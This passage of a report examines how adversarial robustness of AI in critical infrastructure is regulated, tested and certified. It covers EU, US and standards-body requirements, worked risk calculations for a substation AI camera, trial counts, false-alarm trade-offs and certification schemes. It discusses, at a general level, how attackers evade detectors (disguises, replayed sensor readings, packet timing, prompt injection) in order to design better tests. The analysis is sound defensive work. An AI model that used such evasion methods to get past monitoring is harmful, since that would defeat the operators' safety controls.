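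The draft's definitions could affect what testers try. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a *small* change from what would be typical or expected, which would exclude the Marines' cardboard box. Its broader definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The chapter on measures covers both, but a tester who worked only from the first definition could test only tiny pixel changes and miss attacks like the box. The draft is better on language models, where it distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection.

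The standard isn't final. Germany's comment period ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. Even if they keep to that date and the EU cites the standard quickly, providers will have less than eleven months to apply it before Article 15 takes effect for infrastructure.

To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced an exceptional procedure under which a draft that does well in the comment stage can skip the formal vote. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so reviewers' objections may not change the first. Skipping the vote isn't automatic, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records that a related standard on quality management did have one.

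### Joint guidance for operational technology

The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), issued by nine agencies, is meant for operators of plants and networks, whereas Article 15 addresses providers. The guidance is voluntary, but it is more concrete than Article 15 about what should happen before a system goes live.

CISA and its partners recommend testing in stages. The operator begins on equipment built for testing, using simple simulations to try many versions quickly. More realistic trials follow, still away from the live process. These include hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a real controller receives signals from a simulated plant and sends commands back, so engineers can see how the equipment reacts without risking a real tank or turbine. The system should move into the working plant only after sufficient testing, and testing should continue there.

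This order suits adversarial testing well. Erba and colleagues' replay attack, for example, would be easy to try with hardware in the loop. The tester could feed the detector yesterday's readings while the simulated tank overflows, then check whether the controller, the detector and the operators' screens disagree. The guidance advises operators to add adversarial inputs and poisoned data to their threat models and to run regular red-team exercises, but it leaves the choice of attacks to them and does not prescribe this test.

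The agencies also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI operation, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a safety or performance limit. Such thresholds work for a model that slowly becomes less accurate as equipment ages. They are less reliable against a successful attack, because a detector that has accepted forged readings reports normal conditions, and its measured performance may not fall. A fallback trigger therefore needs some information from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as an independent level switch. The guidance mentions the output of alternative sensors as one way to bring a person into the decision.

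An attacker might also try to trigger the fallback. If ten strange readings are enough to switch a treatment plant to manual control, someone who can inject those readings can repeatedly force staff to take over. So the fallback has to be safe to use often, and staff have to know how to use it. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

The guidance advises operators to limit the use of AI that controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices and some processes are too fast for the AI to respond in time. When a system only makes recommendations, staff can handle each recommendation through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

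Even small operators with no testing laboratory can follow the advice on buying and use the contract to make a vendor disclose which AI features a product contains, report signs that the AI may give improper advice, and let the operator switch those features off. The agencies admit that existing international standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of OT. An operator therefore can't yet simply require compliance with an OT standard for AI.

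### The North American power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces mandatory reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. In 2024 it published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations. The paper offers advice for control rooms, and utilities don't have to follow it.

NERC's mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover computer systems whose loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, whether or not they contain AI. Utilities must control access to these systems, manage software changes and respond to incidents, and they can be fined more than $1 million a day for violations. These rules make it harder for an intruder to reach a sensor feed.

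As of 2025, no CIP standard requires testing against adversarial inputs or sets any other requirement specific to AI. CIP-015, which US regulators approved that year, comes closest. It requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their most important control networks and detect unusual activity. A utility can use a learned detector for this, but the standard doesn't require the utility to test how easily an attacker could evade it. The packet-timing attack that Ennaji and colleagues tested could therefore defeat a monitor installed to comply with the standard.

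### Military systems

The US Department of Defense has a more direct requirement for weapons. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 binds the military services and other parts of the department. It requires testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This wording is much closer to describing an adaptive attack than that of Article 15. A test in which people simply walked past a sensor would not meet the requirement.

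The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They can withhold approval if the evidence is too weak, but the directive does not set a maximum failure rate. The department's leadership can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive covers weapons, so it would not apply to an unarmed camera system at a base or a tool that scans military networks.

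The value of a requirement to test against realistic adversaries depends on how well the testers can play the adversary. In 2025, DARPA started SABER, a research programme to build a team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions, using physical and electronic methods as well as attacks on the model. SABER imposes no duty to test, but its creation suggests that the Defense Department did not yet have a standard way of producing the evidence its directive requires.

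### ETSI's baseline and NIST's list of attacks

The joint OT guidance points operators to TS 104 223, a standard from ETSI, a European organisation that writes technical standards for telecommunications. It sets out 13 principles for securing AI models and systems. Under the standard, developers must test what they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test a system before deploying it, with the developers' help. It also recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it, and it doesn't set a pass mark.

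The 2025 NIST reference work by Vassilev and colleagues is also voluntary, and it contains no requirements that an organisation could meet or fail. It classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and describes the known defences and their limits. It is most useful as a checklist. For example, if a product is a language-model assistant and the vendor's report covers only white-box attacks on images, the checklist makes the omission easy to find.

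### How the requirements compare

None of the documents in the table is known to set a numerical limit on successful attacks.

| Document | Who should follow it | What it asks about attacks | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate measures against adversarial examples | Fines, withdrawal from the market |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Providers that choose to use it | Adversarial testing, acceptance criteria, documentation | No presumption of meeting Article 15 |
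| Joint OT guidance | Plant and network operators | Staged tests, red-teaming, fallback thresholds | No penalty |
| NERC's CIP standards | Grid companies | General security, nothing specific to AI as of 2025 | Fines for breaking the general rules |
| Directive 3000.09 | US military | Realistic tests against adaptive adversaries | Officials can refuse approval |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Developers and operators that choose to use it | Security tests before release and deployment | Depends on the contract |
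| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Anyone | A common vocabulary and list of attacks | Nothing |

Most of these documents require a process and a written justification but let the provider or operator set the threshold. This is reasonable because a legal limit on attack success would have to specify the attack, and small differences in that specification can reverse the result. Under a rule requiring 40% robust accuracy, the adversarially trained network that Amini and colleagues tested would pass if the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, but fail if the limit were 16/255. Neither limit covers physical attacks, such as an intruder using a cardboard box to avoid detection.

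A fixed test also goes out of date faster than lawmakers can replace it. False-sign posters from 2025 fooled models that earlier posters rarely fooled, and one language model's measured failure rate more than doubled when Gray Swan updated its benchmark. The EU needed a new regulation just to move a deadline. If the law had specified a set of test attacks in 2024, vendors would by now have trained their products to pass that test.

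Other safety rules do set numerical limits, such as the one failure in a billion hours that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation. Such limits work best for random failures like metal fatigue, and less well for attacks, because attackers adapt. The same product may also need a different threshold at each site, because a missed intruder matters less where a guard and a second fence stand behind the camera. The next section shows how an operator can work out such a threshold.

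One argument against leaving the choice to providers is that a provider that sets a lenient threshold saves money and can sell sooner, while the customers of a water plant bear much of the harm if it fails. Buyers also can't compare products, because two vendors can each report that their product met its acceptance criterion even if one was tested on an old set of images and the other against a month of expert attacks.

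Honest providers can also be wrong about how robust their systems are. Croce and Hein, like Tramèr and colleagues, found that designers often overestimate their own defences. Those designers were researchers who published their methods for others to check, whereas a vendor's confidential technical file gets much less scrutiny. An inspector who reads a well-written justification may be unable to tell that the vendor tested the system against a weak attack.

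Leaving the question to a standard instead of the law doesn't fully solve this, because few outsiders help write standards or see how decisions are made. The German edition of the draft costs at least €149.80 to read. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

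The arguments against a universal robustness threshold are convincing, but they don't justify letting each provider decide how to test. Regulators could require every provider to state the threat model, include an adaptive attack by people who did not build the defence, and report the number of trials and how much the attacker was allowed to change the input. These rules would go out of date slowly because they don't depend on any particular attack. The operator could then choose the threshold, since it knows the site and its fallback. Until the law requires this, a buyer can put the same conditions in the purchase contract.

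## Setting an acceptance criterion for a particular site

An operator can set a maximum attack success rate by working backwards from the loss the site can tolerate. It lists the barriers between a fooled model and that loss, then calculates how often attackers could fool the model without exceeding the tolerable loss. The calculation is simple, but several of its inputs depend on what attackers choose to do.

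### Working back from a tolerable loss

Many industrial companies already rank losses by severity. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), an industry guide to security standards for plants, gives an example scale. Its top category includes a death, an outage of more than a week at one site and a cost above $500 million. Each company sets its own scale and decides how much risk of each kind it can accept.

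The following example is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. A company expects four intrusion attempts a year at an electrical substation. An AI camera watches the fence, a thermal camera covers the same ground, and a guard patrols inside. Intruders fool the AI camera in 20% of attempts, the thermal camera misses 10% of them, and the guard misses half of those who get past both. An alarm from either camera is enough to stop an intruder. If the barriers fail independently, the expected number of undetected intrusions a year is

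4 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.04,

or one every 25 years. Suppose an undetected intrusion costs $20 million on average and the company can accept an expected loss of $200,000 a year. It can then tolerate 0.01 undetected intrusions a year, so the site has four times too many. If the other barriers stay as they are, intruders may fool the AI camera in at most

0.01 / (4 × 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.05, or 5%, of attempts.

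Supporting an attack success rate of 5% or less at 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a successful attack, by the formula for zero successes. Each trial should be a fresh attempt by someone free to choose the method.

This test can also reject good products. A camera that intruders fool only 1% of the time would still fail almost half the time, because the test allows no intruder to succeed. Allowing one or two successes makes the test fairer but requires more trials.

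| Successful attacks allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a camera with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The buyer has to choose a row before testing starts. Adding trials after a failure gives a poor camera extra chances to pass.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a similar test for conventional perimeter sensors in a draft guide, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), with a design goal of 90% detection at 95% confidence. Testers find the weakest spot in each stretch of the perimeter, choose the ways of crossing most likely to work there, such as crawling or jumping, and make 30 attempts. The sensor has to detect all 30. If it misses one and a check finds no fault, the testers make ten more attempts and accept 39 detections out of 40. But 39 out of 40 supports 90% detection with only about 92% confidence,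 and the draft's next step, 48 out of 50, lowers that to about 89%. Allowing one miss while keeping 95% confidence would require 46 attempts.

Testing at the weakest spot is worth copying for AI, but the list of crossing methods is too short because it omits disguises. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* acknowledges that the version of the guide then in force did not account for new technologies that need different testing and acceptance.

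### When one disguise defeats several barriers

The calculation multiplies the barriers' failure rates, which is correct only if they fail independently. A cardboard box can hide a person's heat as well as their shape. If the disguises that fool the AI camera also make the thermal camera miss 80% of intruders, the result is

4 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.32

undetected intrusions a year, or about one every three years. That is eight times the earlier figure, although the AI camera is no worse. To meet the same tolerance, its rate would have to fall to 0.625%, which takes 478 trials without a success to support.

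The guard may not be independent either, because a guard who relies on alarms will look less carefully when there are none. If the guard then misses 90% of intruders, a site whose AI camera meets the 5% limit has 0.018 undetected intrusions a year, even with an independent thermal camera.

An operator can measure this dependence by recording the result at every barrier in each trial. It could also collect disguises that fool the AI camera and test the thermal camera against only those. In the example, a site could keep an AI camera with a 20% miss rate if the thermal camera missed no more than 2.5% of the intruders who had fooled the AI camera. The site would need 119 trials without a miss to support that 2.5% figure. The thermal camera's ordinary test result can't replace these trials, because it comes from people who weren't trying to hide their heat.

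### Guesses about attackers

The company's estimate of four attempts a year affects the requirement as much as any measured rate does. The table keeps the rest of the original example unchanged.

| Expected attempts a year | Highest acceptable rate for the AI camera | Trials without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (one every five years) | 100% | None |
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 4 | 5% | 59 |
| 20 | 1% | 299 |

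A manager who expects one attempt every five years could approve a camera that never works. Past records can't reliably establish the rate of attempts. Even if they were complete, ten years without an attempt would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.3 a year, and one new enemy could change the rate suddenly.

Wyss (2022) writes in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* that to estimate this number, an analyst would have to predict whether someone will want the outcome, find a weakness, obtain the tools, accept the chance of failure and prefer this target to every other one. Wyss, of Sandia National Laboratories, argues that long-term estimates are so uncertain that they can obscure an otherwise clear decision. He considers short-term estimates useful when intelligence points to a particular target.

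The number of attempts also depends on the defences. A better camera may lead some intruders to give up and others to try the gate instead, and the formula leaves out both effects. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examined problems with formulas of this type, which several US infrastructure programmes were then using to set priorities.

Attackers also look for the weakest point. Suppose a fence has ten zones, and intruders evade the camera 2% of the time in nine of them and 50% of the time in the tenth. The average evasion rate across the zones is 6.8%, but an intruder who has watched the site can choose the tenth zone and get past the camera half the time. A patient intruder can also wait for fog. An average over zones and weather is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a prepared attacker.

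*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how conventional risk analysis can lead a defender to spend money badly. In its example, an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. Since B looks more likely to succeed, a defender using conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and spends the whole budget on it.

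But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. In the 40% of cases where it won't, the attacker switches to A. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. An intruder who buys the same AI camera as the site can likewise test a disguise at home and change plans if it fails.

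Finally, the trials cover only the attacks that the testers thought of, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. In the image tests, for example, Square Attack revealed weaknesses that FAB missed.

### Criteria that don't need an attempt rate

An operator can avoid guessing how many intrusions will be attempted by assuming that one will be and setting the highest chance of success it will accept. In the original example, an intruder gets through 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1% of the time. With the shared disguise, this rises to 8%.

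In *Advancing Nuclear Security*, Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025) propose that the US nuclear regulator specify an attacker and set a minimum probability that a plant's whole protection system stops them. A contractor tried the method on a computer model of the Monticello plant in Minnesota, running each attack scenario up to 250 times. The results are confidential. Plants could also use results from live exercises, which would avoid the cost of about $250,000 for a computer model.

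The proposed formulas need correcting before anyone uses them for approval. For simulations, the score is

(wins / runs) × (1 − 1/(2√runs)),

so 250 wins in 250 runs gives 96.8%. With fewer than 33 results, it becomes (wins + 0.5)/(runs + 1), so 32 wins in 32 exercises gives 98.5%. The much smaller sample gets the higher score. Pickrell and colleagues multiply the score from exercises by a separate probability of detection, but if that is 99%, the result is still above 96.8%. The exact lower limits at 95% confidence are 98.8% for the simulations and 91.1% for the exercises.

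Their method for exercises also combines the layers of detection as if they failed independently. The simulations make a separate random draw for detection at each sensor, so they have the same weakness unless the modeller links the draws for sensors that one disguise could defeat.

Wyss recommends ranking attacks by how difficult they are for the attacker, based on how many people an attack needs, what training and tools they must have, whether they need an insider, and how precisely they have to coordinate. Defenders then start with attacks that are both easy and very harmful. An acceptance criterion for a camera might be that two skilled people with their own copy of the product need at least four weeks to develop a successful attack. Testers can measure this directly by recording their hours.

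Wyss argues that the difficulty of an attack changes more slowly than its likelihood. This is less certain for AI, because someone can publish a working pattern or program that cuts the work from a month to an afternoon. The ranking also has to include crude methods, since the phishing evidence suggests that real attackers often prefer them.

Brown and Cox suggest another approach when the attack probabilities are unknown. The defender lists every set of probabilities that fits the available information and chooses the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. For the substation, this means calculating each option's expected loss for one, four and 20 attempts a year, with and without a shared disguise. Spending on a different kind of sensor may then look better than spending on the AI camera, because that sensor helps most in the worst cases.

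### How safety and security standards treat deliberate attacks

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down an overheating reactor vessel. It defines four safety integrity levels. A safety function that acts only when needed fails on 1% to 10% of those occasions at level 1, and on at most 0.01% at level 4. These rates don't allow for an attacker who repeats whatever works, so comparing them with the camera's 5% limit is misleading, even though 5% would fall within level 1.

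The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for a security threat analysis if deliberate attack is reasonably foreseeable. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* criticises the standard for requiring analysis and documentation but no specific protective action. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, goes somewhat further by requiring a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that can withstand the risks identified.

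Voting on a new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the standard's requirements on deliberate attack still apply only to the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers users to IEC 62443 for the rest. A draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, also covers some AI software, but it covers one class of that software only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

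IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, comes closer to what an operator needs. As the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance explains, the initial assessment usually assumes an attack will happen and no safeguards exist. The company then divides the plant into zones. If the possible harm is more than it can tolerate, it also estimates the likelihood of an attack in each zone and adds protective measures until the remaining risk is tolerable. The standard doesn't prescribe a way to estimate the likelihood, and according to the alliance's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, the plant's owner has to choose one.

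The series also defines security levels by the attacker a system should withstand. The lowest covers casual violations. The next covers simple methods, few resources and generic skills, and the highest covers sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist skills and strong motivation. Risktec's *Cyber-security meets functional safety* calls these levels much more subjective than the safety integrity levels, but they are still a good basis for an AI test. A site that expects low-skilled intruders could test with boxes, ordinary disguises and replayed data, while one that needs the highest level would also use white-box and adaptive attacks.

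### What hardening costs in false alarms

Hardening a model usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In tests by Amini and colleagues, adversarial training made a small network misclassify about 2.7 times as many unaltered pictures. That ratio is useful as an illustration, although errors on small pictures aren't the same as false alarms at a fence.

Suppose the substation has ten camera zones and 1,000 harmless movements a day, from things such as foxes, branches and staff. If the ordinary model raises a false alarm for 0.5% of them, the site gets five a day. A hardened model with 2.7 times as many errors gives about 14 a day, or 1.4 per zone. The NRC's draft calls for corrective action when a zone has more than one false or nuisance alarm a day, so only the hardened model would exceed that limit.

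Real intrusions are very rare compared with these alarms. If hardening cuts the share of intruders who fool the camera from 20% to 5%, the camera detects 3.8 of the four attempts a year instead of 3.2, but false alarms rise from about 1,800 to 5,100 a year. The share of alarms that are real falls from one in 570 to one in 1,350.

This matters because staff have to judge each alarm. *PPS Design* (2025), training material from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, defines the probability of detection as the chance that the sensor raises an alarm multiplied by the chance that staff assess it correctly. The substation calculation assumed that staff always assess alarms correctly. With the hardened model, at least one of the two cameras raises an alarm in almost all of the four attempts a year. If staff dismiss 1% of these real alarms as false, and the guard then misses half of those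 intruders, the site has an extra 0.02 undetected intrusions a year, which is twice the total it tolerates.

Hardening was supposed to reduce undetected intrusions from 0.04 to 0.01 a year. If it also made guards dismiss an extra 1.5% of real alarms, the benefit would disappear. An approval test should therefore measure the false alarm rate over several weeks of normal operation and check how guards respond to real alarms when false alarms occur at that rate.

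The site could reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when both cameras detect something, but an intruder would then need to fool only one of them. Even if the AI camera missed only 5% of intruders and the thermal camera 10%, intruders would avoid an alarm in 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% when either camera can raise one. Undetected intrusions would rise to 0.29 a year. Showing the guard both pictures after either camera raises an alarm is safer, because it speeds up the decision without requiring both cameras to detect the intruder.

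### Keeping an approval valid

A test result applies only to the model, settings and installation that were tested. The NRC's draft requires new performance tests after any repair or period out of service, and otherwise at least every six months. AI adds further reasons to retest.

| Change | What may differ | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or alarm threshold | Which disguises work | The full attack test and the false-alarm test |
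| New camera, lens or compression setting | What the model receives | Physical trials at the weakest spots |
| Change to another sensor or to guard patrols | How barriers fail together | Joint trials and the risk calculation |
| Newly published attack | What an attacker can do cheaply | Trials with that attack, adapted to the site |

Version control makes these triggers enforceable. The operator records the exact model file, threshold, camera software and settings used in the approval test, and the contract prohibits the vendor from changing them without notice. The operator also keeps the last approved version to restore if an update fails. For a language-model assistant, the record must include every model that may answer a request.

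Frequent model updates can make statistical approval very difficult. A weekly trial with a new disguise would produce 52 results a year. If none of the attacks succeeded, the operator could be 95% confident that their success rate was below 5.6%, which is close to the substation's requirement. If the vendor replaced the model every three months, each version would get only 13 trials, and the limit would rise to 20.6%. The operator could accept fewer updates, which would delay fixes for known attacks, or pay for a new set of trials each time.

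The NRC's draft includes a testing scheme that operators could adapt. Staff challenge each stretch of the perimeter once a week at its weakest spot, and 50 detections in a year replace the separate performance test. The count restarts after three or more misses.

Between tests, operators can look for successful evasions by reviewing cases where one sensor detects something and the other doesn't, and by regularly checking randomly chosen footage in which the model found nothing. Both are more informative than alarm totals, because a successful evasion produces no alarm.

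Pickrell and colleagues also point out that current US rules discourage nuclear plant operators from improving security voluntarily. The rules don't allow changes that make a security plan less effective, so a voluntary improvement can become a permanent obligation. Under their proposal, a plant could change its security without a lengthy review as long as its score stayed above the minimum. An operator could then also install a less robust model because the guards had improved, so each change would need a new calculation based on current figures.

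The fallback also needs testing. The joint OT guidance recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI operation, but these help only if the replacement works. With the AI camera switched off, the substation would have 4 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.2 undetected intrusions a year, 20 times its tolerance. To make up for the missing camera, extra guards would have to catch 39 of every 40 intruders who got past the thermal camera. A drill can measure how long the guards take to reach their posts and how many test intruders they catch. It should be unannounced and sometimes held at night, because an attacker may cause the outage or wait for one.

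### Should the model pass, or the whole site?

Some buyers may set a limit on the model's own attack success rate and refuse any product that exceeds it. Others may check only whether the whole site's losses stay within the tolerance. The table applies both approaches to the substation, with limits of 5% for the model and 0.01 undetected intrusions a year for the site.

| Intruders fool the AI camera | The thermal camera then misses | Undetected intrusions a year | Model limit | Whole-site limit |
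|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 0.008 | Approve | Approve |
| 4% | 80% | 0.064 | Approve | Reject |
| 20% | 2% | 0.008 | Reject | Approve |
| 20% | 10% | 0.04 | Reject | Reject |

A limit for the model is easier to enforce than one for the whole site. A laboratory can test a product once for many buyers, and the results are comparable if the laboratory uses the same threat model. The vendor is responsible only for the part it controls. The limit also can't be changed to suit a project. In a whole-site calculation, a manager who wants to approve a camera with a 20% rate can assume that the guard misses 10% of intruders instead of half. The result falls from 0.04 to 0.008, and the site passes without any improvement.

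The case for judging the whole site is that fooling a model often isn't enough to cause harm. For example, the production cars that remembered road signs resisted attacks that had worked on the same kind of detector in the laboratory. A limit on the model could also waste money, because a buyer might have to pay for a hardened camera that raises many false alarms when a better thermal camera would have reduced the risk as much.

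The choice can matter a great deal for language-model assistants. Under a strict model limit, every assistant tested against Gray Swan's automated attacker would fail. Under a whole-site approach, an assistant that only drafts work orders could pass if staff really check the drafts, but the same assistant could fail if it were also able to read customer records and send email.

The operator should base acceptance on the whole-site result, which measures the harm the operator wants to prevent, but only if the operator has tested the barriers together and measured the guard's performance. Many sites won't have done this when they buy a system, and they should assume that one disguise can defeat both cameras. For the substation, that means holding the AI camera to a rate of 0.625% rather than 5% until joint trials justify a higher one.

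## Conformity certificates and test marks a buyer can obtain

Few operators can stage 59 attack trials before every purchase, let alone 478, so many will look for a certificate showing that the product has been independently tested. Most available certificates cover the vendor's procedures or the product's ordinary performance. Face recognition is the main field in which laboratories routinely try to deceive a product and publish the result.

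### Who certifies whom

A standards organisation such as ISO publishes requirements. An assessment body, usually a private company, checks a vendor or product against them and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks the assessment body. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German accreditation body, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that each EU country has one such body, a non-profit public authority. Accreditation shows that an assessment body works competently, impartially and independently, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Accreditation of inspection bodies and laboratories*.

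Accreditation applies to a specific activity, and each activity has its own standard. The examples in the last column are invented.

| What the assessment body does | Standard it has to meet | What it might confirm about a perimeter camera |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The vendor has a working procedure for assessing AI risks |
| Certifies products, services and processes | ISO/IEC 17065 | Version 4.2 of the software meets a scheme's requirements |
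| Tests in a laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | The camera detected 290 of 300 people who tried to hide |
| Inspects | ISO/IEC 17020 | The installation at one site matches the approved design |

A company accredited to audit management systems may also sell product certificates that no accreditation body has reviewed, so a buyer needs to check which activity the accreditation covers. Even accreditation for the relevant activity concerns how well the assessor applies a standard, not how demanding the standard is, so an accredited laboratory can correctly carry out a test that uses only a weak attack.

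The vendor usually chooses and pays the assessor. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised this arrangement in the AI Act, which relies on private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. An assessor whose tests defeat too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the vendor's procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to develop or run AI. Auditors read documents, interview staff and check that the organisation follows its own rules, for example on assessing risks and testing systems before release. They don't attack the product, and the standard has no list of attacks and no pass mark.

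A certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit every year. Because it covers the organisation and not a particular model, a vendor can replace the detection model in its camera the day after the audit and keep the certificate.

Two vendors with the same certificate may have done very different work. One may hire experts to attack each release, while the other may have written down why it considers attacks unlikely. The certificate is still useful because a vendor with orderly procedures is more likely to record its model versions and tell customers about changes. A buyer can learn more by asking for the product's risk assessment and checking that the certificate covers the department that builds it.

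### What TÜV Austria examines in a product

The inspection company TÜV Austria runs a product certification scheme called Trusted AI, which it has developed since 2019 with the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Auditors examine documents and interview the developers, then inspect the model and its protection against manipulation. The certificate requires a yearly audit and a new certification after three years, according to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution*. The scheme accepts only supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers. This includes most object detectors but probably excludes language-model assistants and detectors in industrial plants that learn only from normal readings.

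The vendor first has to define the application domain, the range of situations in which the product should work. The definition covers how the inputs arise in practice, the technical conditions for recording them, and how to draw a fair test sample from them. The choice of sample can change the result substantially. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, 80% of a factory's metal parts are blue and 20% are red. A model that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one would score 80% on a random sample but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Similarly, a test sample with few foggy images could hide a perimeter camera's failure in fog.

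The vendor then sets minimum performance requirements, based on the product's purpose, the law and a risk analysis. To pass, the product must score far enough above the minimum that luck is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the model gets 94 of 100 test cases right. A model that was only 90% accurate would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, so the product fails a test at the usual 5% significance level. With 188 correct out of 200, also 94%, the chance falls to 3.2% and the product passes.

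This part of the scheme is stricter than many vendors' own tests, but it measures performance on random samples from ordinary use, not on disguises that an intruder chooses deliberately.

### How the scheme treats attacks

Trusted AI assesses adversarial inputs separately, in three steps. The vendor must first work out how someone could attack the model, including a sensible measure of how much an input has been changed. It must then consider which defences are feasible. Finally, the assessment must use up-to-date attack algorithms that suit the model and its use, and if the product has a special defence, show how much robustness that defence adds.

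These steps correspond well to good research practice, but Schweighofer and colleagues don't give an attack success rate that every product must stay below. The phrase "up-to-date attack algorithms" could mean a standard suite such as AutoAttack or weeks of adaptive work by an expert, and a buyer would need the test report to find out which.

Their description also focuses on small changes to an input. The Marines' cardboard box fits better under the scheme's requirement for inputs unlike anything in the application domain. The vendor must list such situations, test whether the product detects them and provide a fallback. This could catch the box if the vendor had listed that kind of situation. Poisoned training data, privacy attacks and misuse are still listed as future work.

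The company advertises 21 test categories "for protection against external manipulation". It lists them under software development, and they include secure cloud use and protected development environments. These tests help keep intruders out of the vendor's systems, but they don't mean that anyone tried 21 ways of deceiving the model. For products with relevant security risks, Schweighofer and colleagues also call for separate certification under standards such as IEC 62443.

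### Mistakes that auditors found

The auditors' list of common failures is useful even to a buyer who never asks for this certificate. Some vendors had not considered that users might try to manipulate the system. Others had trained and tested a product they meant to sell across Europe on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Some had used image filters to imitate operating conditions instead of recording them. Others kept no record of when the fallback took over, or never tested their input filters separately from the model.

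Data leakage is harder to spot. It occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, for instance because a vendor puts some frames of a video in the training set and other frames of the same video in the test set. One medical data set contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Researchers split the images at random, so some patients appeared in both the training and test sets, and the model learned to recognise features of individual patients. When the researchers put each patient's images in only one set, the model's performance fell.

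The same mistake could invalidate an attack test. If a vendor trains its camera's model on footage of ten volunteers in ten disguises and tests it on other footage of the same people, a high score may show only that the model has learned to recognize those ten people. New testers should bring disguises that the developers haven't seen.

### When the vendor updates the model

A vendor that changes a certified model without authorisation will generally lose the Trusted AI certificate, because the statistical tests apply only to the exact parameters tested. Schweighofer and colleagues think a careful update should be possible if the new model goes through the same assessment. But repeated testing gives inadequate models more chances to pass by luck. If a vendor submits ten inadequate versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

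One suggested correction, the fallback procedure (unrelated to a non-AI fallback), divides the total permitted risk of a wrong approval among the planned versions. If a version passes, its share carries over to the next version, but if it fails, that share is lost.

The substation camera from the previous section must keep the attack success rate at or below 5%. The vendor plans four versions, and the total risk of wrongly approving any of them should stay at 5%. Each version starts with a quarter of that risk, or 1.25%. The table shows how many trials each version must complete without a successful attack if all earlier versions pass.

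| Version | Permitted risk of a wrong approval | Trials without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 86 |
| 2 | 2.50% | 72 |
| 3 | 3.75% | 65 |
| 4 | 5.00% | 59 |

If version 2 fails, version 3 has only its own 1.25% and needs 86 trials. The four versions need at least 282 trials in total, compared with 236 if the operator repeated the original test for each. The increase is modest, and it prevents a vendor from resubmitting until a version passes by chance. Schweighofer and colleagues present the procedure as part of continuing research, so a buyer who wants it should put it in the contract.

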